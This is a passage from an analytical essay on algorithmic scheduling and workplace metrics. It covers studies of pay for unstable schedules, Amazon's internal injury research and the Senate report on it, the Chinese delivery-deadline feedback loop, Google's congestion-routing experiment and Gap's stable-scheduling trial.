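Managers also affect schedules. *Managerial Incentives, Operational Decisions, and Firm Outcomes* examines a retail chain that changed its store managers' pay to put more emphasis on corporate goals. Managers put in less effort, and their sales forecasts, staffing plans and later adjustments all got worse. Stepick cites research suggesting that some managers punish workers who turn down extra hours by giving them worse schedules. Nurses' schedules became volatile when their colleagues took time off, which could also happen with a paper rota.

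Surveys can rarely separate these causes. The Shift Project asks whether the employer or the worker decides the schedule, but "the employer" could mean a manager with a spreadsheet, a program at headquarters, or a manager editing a program's draft. Workers may not know which. The *Shift Project Newsletter* (2025) summarizes a study in which workers with less than two weeks' notice more often felt that their supervisors treated them unfairly. Some of them may have been blaming a supervisor for a schedule that software drew up.

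A researcher would need the program's draft, the schedule the manager published and the hours people worked to separate the software's effects from the manager's. If the draft contained ten clopenings and the published schedule contained 14, the manager must have added at least four. Differences between the published schedule and the hours worked would reveal changes made after publication. The employer would also have contributed to the ten clopenings in the draft, because it could have set a longer minimum rest between shifts. Studies of overrides come closest to having these records, because identifying an override requires knowing what the program proposed.

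### Pay and flexibility in return

Some people want variable hours. A student may prefer a job with different shifts each week, as long as they can choose them. Employers' associations argue that variable schedules give workers flexibility and chances to advance. Economic theory suggests that a job with a bad schedule should pay more, because otherwise people would take other jobs.

Fugiel (2022), in *Compensation for Unstable and Unpredictable Work Schedules*, compares an unstable work schedule to a financial option because the employer has the right, but not the obligation, to use the worker's time. The buyer of a financial option pays for that right, but LanguageLine's interpreters had to stay free of competing work and were unpaid when the company did not need them.

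Fugiel used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth from 2011 to 2018 to test whether workers get anything in return for unstable schedules. The survey covers all major industries and follows workers as they change jobs and schedules. Workers with unstable schedules were paid no more than those in comparable jobs with stable schedules, and they were less satisfied with their jobs. They were also 10 percentage points less likely to stay with the same employer for two years, according to Equitable Growth's *New research shows unstable schedules do not offer more flexibility*.

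Workers with unstable or unpredictable hours didn't get more flexibility either. A typical worker had a 56% chance of reporting a flexible schedule as a benefit of the job if their schedule was stable and predictable, compared with 43% if their hours were unstable and 39% if they were unpredictable. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since Fugiel distinguishes unstable hours from flexible ones by how much control the worker has. The result on pay is more informative because the definitions don't rule out higher pay for the inconvenience.

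Many workers would accept lower pay for more stability. Schneider and Harknett cite a Federal Reserve survey in which half of workers preferred a stable job to a variable one that paid "somewhat more", and 40% still preferred it when the variable job paid "a lot more". Fugiel describes an experiment by the economists Mas and Pallais, who offered applicants for call-center jobs different combinations of pay and hours. On average, applicants would give up 20% of their wages for a standard workweek. Most put little value on setting their own hours, but at least a quarter would take an 11% pay cut to do so. A single schedule for everyone would therefore suit some workers badly, even if it were completely predictable.

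Fugiel found that the disadvantages of unstable schedules were no greater when unemployment was high. They should have been if the pay is missing because workers have too little bargaining power to demand it. Union members in the survey had unpredictable schedules about as often as other workers, though other studies that Fugiel cites find that union members less often have variable hours. Both results could hold if unions do more to limit swings in hours than to secure early notice.

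Fugiel favors laws that require *predictability pay*, extra pay that an employer owes for changing a shift at short notice. If this pay were included in labor costs, even scheduling software that only minimizes those costs would tend to avoid late changes.

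## Company records on warehouse rates and delivery deadlines

Surveys can show that workers are worse off, but internal documents are more likely to show what the employer knew. In December 2024 the Senate HELP committee published details of several Amazon studies on whether the pace of work in its warehouses was injuring people.

### What the Senate staff saw

The majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, who answered to its chairman, Bernie Sanders, wrote *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). Over 18 months they heard from nearly 500 current and former workers and interviewed 135. Amazon gave them 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff, and no emails. According to ABC News, the company said it had produced "thousands of pages", which is consistent with the committee's count if the documents were long.

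Only eight of the documents concerned Amazon's own research on speed and injuries. The staff learned of this research from testimony in the company's appeal against safety citations in Washington State, and then asked for the documents by name.

The workers volunteered, so their accounts can't show how common a problem is. Amazon points out that 135 people are a tiny fraction of its more than 800,000 US employees. The internal documents don't depend on volunteers, but the staff saw only some of them. The staff were also arguing for legislation, and their report lists seven bills for Congress to pass.

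### From a slow week to a write-up

Amazon tracks a worker's rate in items per hour, the "takt time" between scans, and idle time. The targets leave a little slack. One packer near St. Louis had to pack 80 boxes an hour, and her card allotted 37 seconds to each box. At that pace, 80 boxes take about 49 minutes, which leaves about 11 minutes of each hour for everything else. She said the 37 seconds applied whether a box held one item or 30.

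Amazon calls a worker's unknown idle time "time off task" once it passes an hour in a shift. In December 2023, a worker at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, attributed 48 minutes of idle time to several trips to the restroom. The manager subtracted 14 minutes for walking there and back and gave the worker a written warning for the other 34.

Amazon has a separate process for slow work. Each week it compares entry-level workers with others doing the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may receive an automatic write-up. Repeated write-ups lead to dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that this is rare. Workers are exempt until they have worked 160 hours, and in any week when they spend less than five hours on the task.

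A company document from 2020 records a further limit, under which the system picked out only those of the slowest 5% who worked at half the expected rate or less. The committee's staff do not know whether this limit still applies. If the expected rate is 300 items an hour, the limit protects everyone who handles more than 150, so nobody gets a write-up in a week when everyone does. Without the limit, some people are always in the slowest 5%, however fast everyone works.

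Amazon argues that its expectations are achievable because they are based on the team's own pace, adjusted for factors such as the season. Using the team's pace protects workers from targets that hardly anyone can meet, but the standard still rises if workers speed up because they fear a write-up.

Many workstations also have games in which a worker advances by working faster. A low-level manager showed the committee's staff an auditing program that attributes a 20% increase in productivity over time to the games. Amazon says the games are voluntary and that it does not intend them to make people work faster.

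### Project Soteria

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. The company set up Project Soteria to find out why. The team called it Amazon's first comprehensive causal analysis of injuries. The study used data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and covered 42 variables, including customer demand, staffing, the weight workers lifted and disciplinary write-ups.

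Injury was most strongly related to the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury also doubled after a first write-up for slow work, and more than doubled after a second write-up or a final warning. The team suspected that stress and fear of dismissal caused the increase.

In response to the pandemic, Amazon also stopped monitoring rates in early March 2020, paused write-ups for slow work two weeks later, and gave workers unlimited unpaid time off until May. Soteria's team concluded that the pause in discipline had helped reduce injuries. It also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off lowered an average full-time worker's likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

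So many things changed that spring that it is hard to be confident about the effect of any one of them. The estimates also cover only reported injuries. Someone with a sore back who can take two days off may recover before the strain becomes an injury, or may never report it. The team's estimates also differ from each other. It predicted that cutting the unpaid time allowance from 40 hours to 26 would raise injury reporting by 25%, but the first estimate implies a rise of only about 16%. Unpaid time may have a stronger effect than other time off, but the gap suggests that neither number is precise.

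The team asked Amazon's leaders to keep discipline paused while it continued its research, and to test more generous time off at a limited number of sites. The leaders refused both requests and asked for "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries without affecting productivity or on-time delivery.

In August 2020 the team proposed a smaller change, writing up the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%. Amazon used the 3% threshold when it restarted discipline that October, but later returned to 5%. The company says it never used Soteria, so the temporary change may have come from elsewhere. If it did come from Soteria, Amazon was more responsive than the committee's summary suggests.

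While write-ups for speed were paused, managers issued more write-ups for behavior, attendance and safety, so the pause did not entirely remove the pressure on workers.

### As fast as possible at the same risk

After the refusals, Soteria's team began to solve a different problem. It had set out to find policies that would reduce injuries. Its August 2020 document instead looks for policies that "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. As an optimization problem, this is:

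- choose the rate r and a set of policies z to make r as large as possible;
- subject to p(r, z) ≤ p\*, where p is the likelihood of injury and p\* is the threshold.

The team calculated that workers who pick items at robotics warehouses could pick 341 items an hour, up 21% from 282 at the time, with no change in the injury rate. This depended on seven other changes, including raising unpaid time off by more than 600%, filling every planned position (26% more staff than usual) and issuing far more write-ups. The increase in write-ups is a strange condition, since the same document associates them with injuries. The model was also fitted to 28 weeks of data, which is weak evidence for what would happen if a warehouse made all seven changes at once. The committee's staff found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

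The formulation still matters because it changes who benefits from a safety improvement. Suppose extra time off lowers the risk of injury by 15%. Workers keep that gain if the aim is to reduce injuries, but if the aim is to maximize speed while keeping risk below a threshold, the work rate can rise until the risk is back where it started. With the threshold set at the current injury rate, safety measures would allow faster work but would not reduce injuries.

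The harm therefore appears in the constraint but still not in the objective. A constraint set at the right level can protect people well. If Amazon had set the threshold at the average injury rate of other warehouses, the same calculation would have required safer work or a slower pace.

### Rotating jobs and pausing robots

Soteria's team made two more proposals. From April to June 2021, a warehouse in Washington State tried moving pickers to another job for at least a quarter of each shift. Musculoskeletal injuries (those to muscles, joints and tendons) fell by 50%. The average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start.

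The trial covered one site over a few months, and the committee's account omits the number of injuries, so the true effect could be much smaller than 50%. But the trade-off between safety and speed was temporary, according to the company's own figures. Amazon considered trying rotation at eight more sites in 2022. It has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but the committee's staff found no evidence that it made this program permanent.

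The other proposal concerned the robots that carry tall shelves to each picker, often one right after another. The team recommended a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before the next shelf arrived. In 2022 Amazon's leaders had a second internal team review the evidence for this recommendation, and dropped the pilot on that team's advice.

### A limit of 1,940 movements

Around 2021 another group, Project Elderwand, studied how many times a picker could repeat the same movement before the strain on the lower back became too great. It put the upper limit at 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour excluding an hour of breaks. The average picker handled 2,398 items a shift, and pickers at some sites could handle more than 3,000.

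| Items picked per hour | What the figure represents |
|---|---|
| 216 | Elderwand's upper limit |
| 266 | Average in Elderwand's data |
| 282 | Rate at the time of Soteria's 2020 analysis |
| 341 | Soteria's maximum with seven other changes |
| 350–450 | Expected rates that four pickers reported to the committee |

Elderwand's team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal injury by 19.1%. The number of movements would fall by exactly the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to movements. The team also found that each additional 100 items in a shift raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If that is a relative increase, the limit would prevent only 3% or 4% of injuries. The evidence that the limit would reduce mechanical strain on the back is therefore stronger than the forecast of fewer injuries.

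To enforce the limit, the team wanted to adapt software that already offered pickers a 30-second break each hour, so that it would stop assigning work to anyone going too fast. The breaks would have had to be much longer than the existing ones, which add up to less than five minutes a shift. A picker working at the average pace reaches 1,940 items after about seven hours and 17 minutes, and would need about an hour and 43 minutes of extra rest.

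The team planned a small trial first, to see how much the breaks would disrupt operations. The team warned in its document that the sample would be too small to show whether injuries fell. Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. A company witness in the Washington case said the software "was not able to enforce the upper limits". If so, the trial showed that the tool could not keep pickers below 1,940 movements, but did not establish whether staying below that number would reduce back injuries. Amazon could also have lowered the expected rate without new software.

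### Amazon's replies

Amazon rejects the report's central claim. It argues that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as deliveries got faster, but that they fell over five years instead. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers and removing steps from the process, not to pushing people harder.

If delivery times can fall without anyone working faster, next-day delivery doesn't have to mean faster picking. But this also weakens Amazon's own argument, because the trend in delivery times is then not evidence about the effect of working faster.

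The company calls Soteria "analytically unsound" and outdated. It relies on the second internal team, Core AI, made up of economists, engineers and applied scientists. Core AI analyzed data from May 2020 to March 2022 and found no significant causal link between speed and injury. Faster workers in its data were injured less, and those who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that slower workers might have less skill and more "frailty", which it defined as an "intrinsic likelihood of injury".

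Austin Nichols, an economist and member of Core AI, later testified that Soteria had not controlled for other factors that could explain its results. He also disagreed that the pause in discipline had reduced injuries. Amazon adds that a Washington judge heard this evidence and ruled that the state had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous.

Amazon describes Elderwand as a routine review by its ergonomists and lists other improvements it has made. Software now directs workers to pick and store products between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which the company says reduced cumulative force by an average of 5% on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder. Some sites have adjustable workstations and redesigned packing stations. Amazon also objects to the committee's use of anonymous accounts that the company cannot check, and says it acted on more than 200,000 pieces of safety feedback from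 employees in 2023.

Core AI's paper is more cautious than Amazon's use of it. The team did not know what rates workers were expected to meet, and acknowledged that people with high targets might rush and get hurt. It could compare a worker's speed and injuries only on the same day, so it could not tell whether someone was slow before getting hurt or because of it. The team evaluated only the proposal to slow the robots, not Soteria's recommendations on time off or discipline, although Nichols criticized those on discipline in his testimony.

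### How the choice of workers could mislead both teams

Both teams compared people who differed in more than their speed or their disciplinary record, which can be misleading. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 pickers. A hundred of them already have sore backs, and each of these has a 10% chance of a recorded injury this year. The other 900 each have a 4% chance. Pain slows people down, so 40 of the slowest 50 pickers have sore backs. Suppose also that Amazon writes up those 50 and that the write-ups have no effect on anyone.

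About 4.4 of the 50 will be injured, or 8.8%, compared with about 42 of the other 950, or 4.4%. An analyst who looks at discipline will find that a write-up doubles the risk of injury, as Soteria did at some sites, while one who looks at speed will find that slow workers are injured twice as often as fast ones, much as Core AI did. Both findings fit the numbers because soreness causes the slowness, the write-ups and many of the injuries.

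If a 10% higher target raised everyone's risk by a fifth, neither comparison would reveal it, because both compare different people at one time rather than the same people at different paces.

A similar problem could explain Soteria's finding that injuries increase with the number of items handled. Busy sites have high rates and may hire many newcomers, who could be more likely to get hurt because they are inexperienced. An Amazon witness made this kind of objection to a third internal study, from 2022, which had not accounted for how long workers had been employed. The study found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at one type of robotics warehouse, but a weak one or none at several other types.

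The same doubt applies to Soteria's result on time off. According to an internal document on job rotation, people with little unpaid time left may be more prone to injury whatever their job. They may have used up their time because they were already unwell.

A trial could settle much of this. Amazon could have inserted the 10-to-15-second gaps at randomly chosen stations and left the others alone, so that sore and healthy workers were equally common in both groups. The pilot that Core AI advised against could have done this. The company did approve a trial of more frequent safety meetings for new workers, and concluded that the meetings reduced musculoskeletal injuries.

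Frailty may explain why some of Amazon's workers are injured more than others, but it can explain why Amazon's warehouses have more injuries than other companies' only if Amazon hires frailer people. It is also a weak defense of the work rate, because an employer who knows that some of its staff are easily hurt has a reason to set a pace they can manage.

### Injury rates up to 2025

US employers must record injuries that need more than first aid. The committee's staff calculated Amazon's warehouse rate from the company's own filings with the federal safety regulator and compared it with official averages:

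| Recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Amazon prefers this comparison because its warehouses are large, with an average of 1,400 workers at the sites it includes. But Amazon runs about two-thirds of the warehouses in the right-hand column and employs nearly 80% of their workers, so that column's average largely reflects Amazon's own rate. The average for warehouses of all sizes in 2023 was 4.8. The staff also calculated a rate for all non-Amazon warehouses, and Amazon's rate was nearly double that in every year from 2017 to 2023. In courier and express delivery, a separate category, Amazon's 2023 rate was 6.3, below the industry average of 9.7.

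The table also shows that almost all of the improvement in the injury rate between 2019 and 2023 came in 2020, when Amazon paused discipline for slow work. The rate rose again in 2021, after discipline had resumed, and by 2023 it was back at its 2020 level. This timing complicates Amazon's argument about falling injuries. It fits Soteria's conclusion, but it would also fit any other temporary effect of the pandemic.

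*Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, puts Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of other warehouses. It also reports that 38% of Amazon's US workers were at sites where the recordable injury rate had risen since 2023.

Amazon announced that its US warehouse rate fell by 16% in 2025 and by 39% over six years. If the starting point is the 9.0 in the table, the rate was about 6.5 in 2024 and about 5.5 in 2025, so there was little or no progress between 2023 and 2024. Some of the 2025 drop may have causes outside Amazon, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* reports a third consecutive annual decline across US private industry.

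Amazon also emphasizes the 79% fall since 2019 in injuries that keep people off work at its US warehouses. An employer can lower that number by making work safer or by giving injured people lighter duties. A National Employment Law Project analysis reported in The Nation (2024) found that Amazon had 5.1 injuries leading to a job transfer per 100 workers, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry. Amazon replied that the reporting categories are subjective and that its competitors use different codes. In Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024), a spokesperson said there was "zero truth" to the claim that Amazon systematically under-reports injuries.

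### Delivery deadlines that learn from rushed trips

Amazon's standard depends on how fast its workers already go. Chinese food-delivery platforms have had a similar feedback loop, in which software set delivery deadlines based on riders' past trips. On the two largest platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, riders who missed a deadline could lose part of their pay. Many riders sped, ran red lights or rode against traffic to arrive on time. The software recorded how long each trip took but not whether the rider had broken traffic rules, so it used dangerous trips as evidence that a route was quick.

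In a simple model, a deadline based on recent trip times keeps falling even though lawful trips get no faster. Lawful trips on a route take from 26 to 34 minutes, depending on lights and elevators, with every time in that range equally likely. The platform sets the deadline at the average of recent trips, which is 30 minutes. Riders with an easy trip arrive early, and those who would be late break enough rules to arrive in exactly 30 minutes. The average of the recorded trips is now 29 minutes, which becomes the next deadline. The deadline then falls to about 28.4 minutes, then 28.1, and continues toward 26, which riders can meet lawfully only on the fastest possible trip.

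Nobody in this example decides to make riders speed. The predictions look good because every order arrives on time. The deadline would stay at 30 minutes if all the riders obeyed the law and accepted being late half the time. But no single rider can keep it there alone, and each one who tries loses money.

If the platform adds a fixed allowance to the average, the deadline stops falling. With a one-minute allowance, it settles at 30 minutes, although half the trips still require some rule-breaking. With a four-minute allowance, it settles at 34 minutes and nobody has to speed.

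In Lai Youxuan's investigation *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, which the Chinese magazine Renwu published in September 2020, a former manager of a Meituan delivery station recalled that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometer delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Across the industry, the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than three years earlier. Lai also cited police figures showing that in Shanghai, a delivery rider was killed or injured every two and a half days on average in the first half of 2017. In Chengdu, police recorded nearly 10,000 traffic violations by riders and 155 deaths and injuries in seven months of 2018.

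These figures do not show how much of the change came from the feedback loop. The station manager learned of the shorter limits through notices from the company, so people set at least some of them. Better assignment of orders can also shorten deliveries without anyone riding faster. The casualty figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many riders there were and how far they rode.

The companies responded within days. Ele.me announced a button that would let customers give a rider five or ten extra minutes, which made the rider's safety depend on the customer's generosity. Meituan promised eight minutes of leeway on each order. This works like the allowance in the example, as long as Meituan does not later offset it by promising customers faster delivery.

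In July 2021 China's market regulator and six other bodies told platforms not to base performance requirements on the "strictest algorithm", and to relax delivery deadlines. That September, Meituan said it calculates four estimates for each order and uses the longest. One comes from its predictive model, and the others act as minimums based on factors such as distance. Such a minimum stops deadlines from getting shorter and shorter if the company does not derive it from the same rushed trips.

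Since March 2022, Chinese rules on algorithms have required platforms that assign work to protect workers' rights when they distribute orders and set pay and hours. Regulators began another campaign in November 2024 and named short deadlines as a cause of traffic violations and accidents. Meituan then promised to phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of 2025. Removing the fines weakens the loop because riders have less reason to produce misleading data. But if lateness still lowers a score that determines which orders a rider gets, much of the pressure will remain.

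### Why the harm continued

The delivery loop most plausibly began as an oversight. Engineers wanted accurate predictions and recorded trips were the obvious data, but recorded times are a poor proxy for how long a rider who obeys the law would take. Meituan chose to make the cuts it announced to its stations, though Lai's figures do not establish that managers foresaw the crashes. Both companies must have known about the problem after September 2020, so any deadline that still required speeding was a known trade-off. Riders also told Lai that the navigation sometimes sent them the wrong way along a street, a malfunction that correcting the directions would fix whatever the deadline.

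Amazon's refusals in 2020 are the clearest known example of a trade-off. Even if Soteria's estimate was wrong, the company's leaders rejected what their own researchers had told them would improve safety. Core AI's criticisms came two years later, so they can't have influenced the decision.

The 2022 decision not to slow the robots is harder to classify. By then the leaders had an analysis concluding that speed did no harm, and they may have believed it. If they did and it was wrong, the decision came from a mistaken belief about injuries, which a proper trial might have corrected. But Core AI had also recommended looking for measures that would not substantially reduce productivity, so better evidence might not have been enough to change the decision.

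Some of the harm at Amazon came from errors that neither raised output nor served any other objective. The committee's staff found that the company had dismissed injured workers who were on approved medical leave, often because its time-tracking systems had failed. Accurate leave records would have protected these workers whatever the work rate.

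## Field experiments that changed routes or schedules

Amazon's two research teams disagreed about speed and injuries partly because both compared workers who differed in more than speed. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing something in places or on days chosen independently of how well things are going. Google did this with its routes in ten US cities, and the clothing retailer Gap did it with shifts at 28 of its stores.

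### A penalty on the busiest roads

Arora and Kreidieh announced Google's results in July 2026, along with a paper in the journal *Nature Cities*. The experiment covered ten US cities (Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Atlanta, Miami, Chicago, Seattle, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Salt Lake City). In each city, the researchers used past traffic data to pick about 100 road segments with recurring bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic. They then made the routing engine penalize those segments, so that any route through them scored worse than it would on travel time alone.

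Suppose the highway takes 30 minutes, another route takes 31, and the engine adds a two-minute penalty for a congested stretch of the highway. The engine would normally propose the highway, but with the penalty it scores the highway at 32 and proposes the other route. If the other route took 35 minutes, the engine would still propose the highway. The size of the penalty therefore limits how much time a detour can add, although penalties could add up on a route that crosses several penalized segments.

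The modified engine favored alternatives with similar travel times and similar types of road. The change altered the route of under 2% of the trips Google observed.

This is a small change to the objective. The engine still plans one trip at a time, but the penalty roughly accounts for the delay each car causes others on a crowded road, as a congestion toll would, without charging drivers.

### Comparing days instead of drivers

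Giving new routes to randomly chosen drivers and comparing those drivers with everyone else does not measure the routes' effect correctly, because the two groups share the roads. For example, if 1,000 drivers all have 30-minute trips and Google moves 20 of them to a route that takes 31 minutes, the trips of the other 980 might shorten to 29.9 minutes because their road is a little emptier. Comparing the two groups would make the new routing appear to add 1.1 minutes per trip. In fact it saves 78 minutes in total, since 20 people lose a minute each and 980 gain a tenth of a minute each.

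To measure that gain, the researchers had to compare whole cities with and without the change. They used a *switchback* design, in which, over six months, each city had the modified routing on some days and the ordinary routing on others. Each city's road layout and most of its drivers were the same on both kinds of day.

Ride-sharing companies have a similar problem, because a driver who picks up one passenger is unavailable to the next. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) uses one platform's past data, including records from its top 50 regions, to work out which pattern of switching would give the smallest error. The outcome was whether a person who opened the app then requested a ride.

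Switchback experiments can understate an effect when people remember what they learned on earlier days. A driver who discovers a good alternative on a treatment day may take it again on a control day, making the two kinds of day look more alike. Some drivers in Takoma Park similarly kept using their shortcut after the roadworks ended.

Daily switching also cannot show how people respond to a lasting change. In an interview with LAist, the economist Matthew Turner warned that spreading traffic over more streets relieves congestion only temporarily, because easier driving leads people to drive more. People are unlikely to start driving because the roads are slightly faster every other day. If Google made the change permanent and new trips filled the freed road space, drivers could lose the gain in speed while the roads that took the diverted traffic stayed busier.

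### Small gains for many drivers

| Outcome on treatment days | Change |
|---|---|
| Speed on the targeted segments | about 2% faster |
| Fuel used per unit of distance on the targeted segments | 0.5% to 1.0% lower |
| Speed on all affected segments | about 0.35% faster |
| Speed on all affected segments at morning and afternoon peaks | about 0.5% faster |

The affected segments include roads that gained traffic as well as those that lost it. A driver whose whole 30-minute trip ran along these segments would save about six seconds, or nine at the busiest times. That is about what the 980 drivers save in the example above. The savings add up in a large city, although no driver would notice them.

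Google's researchers estimated these effects with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which bases the estimate for each city and hour of the day partly on data from the others. If one city's data are noisy, the model pulls its estimate toward those of other cities. This lets researchers detect very small effects, but it may make the cities look somewhat more alike than they are.

Speeds on road segments do not fully show how detours affected the drivers who took them, because a driver can go faster on every road and still arrive later if the route is longer. Similarly, a car that uses 1% less fuel per mile but drives 10% farther burns about 9% more fuel. With under 2% of trips altered, even detours of 10% would add at most about 0.2% to the total distance driven, so a saving across the whole network is plausible. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that it could be thousands of tons of CO2 equivalent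 per city per year.

Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, offer an explanation for why moving so few cars helps. They compared New York City with other large US cities to study the $9 toll it introduced in January 2025 for cars entering the busiest part of Manhattan. Speeds rose by 11% inside the toll zone and also rose outside it, especially on roads leading into it. The researchers concluded that travel time climbs steeply on crowded roads, so removing a few cars speeds up the rest considerably. On such roads, a detour that adds a minute or two to one driver's trip can save the other drivers more time in total.

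It is less clear how much a larger intervention would add. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016) modeled the morning rush in five cities with trips inferred from mobile phone records. It found that a central routing system would save drivers significant time even if it gave only moderate weight to the common good. A model of Rio de Janeiro during the 2016 Olympics showed less room for improvement. According to *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, drivers who kept to their usual routes had trips up to 7% longer than drivers who took the fastest route for themselves. The gap was the same when the other drivers took the routes that were best for everyone, so selfish routing had already captured most of the benefit.

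### Roads that gained traffic

In Atlanta, the modified routing moved cars off the central highway and onto many other road segments, mostly around the edge of the region. A few very busy segments lost a lot of traffic, and many gained a little. Arora and Kreidieh report that the outer roads kept higher average speeds and lower overall emissions even with the extra cars.

Their results cover speed, travel time, fuel and emissions, but not noise, crashes or the number of people living beside the roads that gained traffic. The preference for similar types of road gives residents some protection, since a car leaving one highway will tend to go to another. But it is only a preference, and a main road with shops and a school can be the same type as one that runs past warehouses. In the example of the highway and the side street, a penalty on the highway would have sent more cars past the houses.

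Google could have measured at least one of these outcomes. Google Research's *Introducing Mobility AI* describes using hard braking, which correlates strongly with crashes, to find dangerous places and predict future collisions. Google could have compared hard braking on treatment and control days on the roads that gained traffic. Noise is harder to observe from phones, but the number and speed of passing cars would give a fair estimate.

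Lower fuel use does not necessarily mean that people who live nearby are better off. Cook and colleagues found that New York's toll raised speeds in the zone by 11% but had little effect on air quality, so a 2% gain in speed would probably not make the air noticeably cleaner.

The experiment improved the objective by including the delay that drivers cause one another, which individual routing leaves out. But the new objective still omitted harm to residents. It could make a quiet road busier to raise drivers' average speed, and the published results would not show this.

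### The argument over consent

At the end of August, Smith (2026) objected on the conservative site RedState that Google had rerouted people without asking them. The summary of the article, *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, also acknowledged that congestion had improved. In online discussions, some people asked whether Google had worked with city planners, and whether an ethics board had reviewed the test as it would a medical trial.

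Google's researchers had already argued in July that the alternative routes took a similar time, that the change affected few trips, and that drivers who used no app also benefited. They did not say how many minutes the detours added, so it is hard to tell whether "the long way" or "similar" describes them better.

In this experiment, the engine passed over some drivers' best route to benefit other people, while those drivers presumably still assumed that the app was choosing routes for their benefit. Google could also point out that it regularly changes its routing without asking anyone and that drivers accept this, but an ordinary update aims to give each user a better route. An extra minute matters little on most trips, but it can matter to someone about to miss a train, and the app can't identify those trips.

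A setting in the app would answer much of this objection. Drivers could agree to take routes that reduce congestion but are slightly slower, perhaps by up to two minutes. Google got its results by altering under 2% of trips, so volunteers might be enough if enough of them use the roads where rerouting helps. Researchers in Amsterdam and Helsinki have studied how drivers respond when an app asks them to give up some time and explains why.

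Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky (2022), in *Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives*, designed a system that offers individual drivers a reward for taking a different route. It chooses offers to minimize total travel time, taking drivers' preferences into account. In experiments, it reduced congestion on highways and arterial roads by up to 11%. The same method can minimize other quantities, such as carbon emissions. In principle a city could also include traffic on residential streets, though someone would have to decide how much weight to give it and who pays the drivers.

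Both solutions are for drivers, who at least chose to use the app. People living along a road that gained traffic had no such choice and cannot opt out. Their city could represent them, but Arora and Kreidieh do not mention any of the ten cities helping to design the experiment or approve the roads. Around Amsterdam, by contrast, a European project called SOCRATES 2.0 has tried to bring public and private organizations together to guide traffic across the network. Involving a public authority gives residents someone to complain to, though it does not guarantee them a hearing, as Boston's timetable shows.

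### Steadier shifts at Gap

In *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (2018), Williams, Lambert, Kesavan and colleagues describe working with Gap to change workers' schedules at stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas. They randomly assigned 19 stores to the new practices and 9 to a control group, and followed them for 35 weeks from November 2015 to August 2016.

All 28 stores had two weeks' notice of schedules and no on-call shifts, because Gap was introducing both policies throughout the country. It had been among the retailers that New York's attorney general questioned about on-call work in 2015. The experiment therefore says nothing about the effect of those two policies. It tested five further practices:

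- **Stable shift structure.** Managers used the same starting and finishing times from one day to the next as far as they could.
- **Core scheduling.** Individual workers got more consistent shifts from week to week.
- **Part-time plus.** A core group of part-time workers received a "soft" guarantee of at least 20 hours a week.
- **Shift swapping.** Workers could trade shifts with each other through a phone app.
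- **Targeted staffing.** Some stores added staff at times when the data suggested that they had too few people for the number of customers.

Most of these act as constraints or near-constraints on the schedule. Managers still had to cover the store's busy hours but had fewer ways to do it.

Schedules in the treatment stores became more consistent. The first report put the increase in median sales at 7%, a figure that news coverage repeated widely. The later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert, Williams and Pendem, 2022), estimates that sales rose by 3.3% and hours of labor fell by 1.8%, which together raised productivity (sales per hour of labor) by 5.1%.

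A store that sells $100,000 worth of clothes a week with 1,000 hours of labor would, after the change, sell $103,300 worth with 982 hours. At $15 an hour, it would save $270 in wages, and its sales would rise by $3,300 before subtracting the cost of the clothes. A scheduling program that only minimizes wages would count the $270 but not the much larger increase in sales. It might miss the $270 too, because that saving depends on people working differently when their hours are steady, and such a program treats how people work as fixed.

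Workers benefited too. In a separate report on health, Williams and colleagues found that workers' self-reported sleep quality improved by 6% to 8% and that stress fell among parents. This is stronger evidence than the surveys' link between unstable schedules and poor sleep, because the stores that changed were chosen at random.

With only 28 stores, nine of them in the control group, a few unusual stores could shift the estimates a good deal. The drop from 7% to 3.3% shows how much the estimate depends on the method of analysis. Because the stores adopted the practices as a package, it is also hard to tell which practices mattered. The fall in total hours suggests that the extra sales did not come simply from more labor, but moving staff to busy times could still explain part of the gain, even if nobody's schedule became steadier.

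### Instability from headquarters

Williams and colleagues found that much of the schedule instability at Gap came from the company's own headquarters. Stores received inaccurate information about shipments, promotions changed at the last minute, and managers looked for extra people to tidy the store when executives visited. Retailers usually defend last-minute schedule changes by saying that customer numbers can differ from the forecast.

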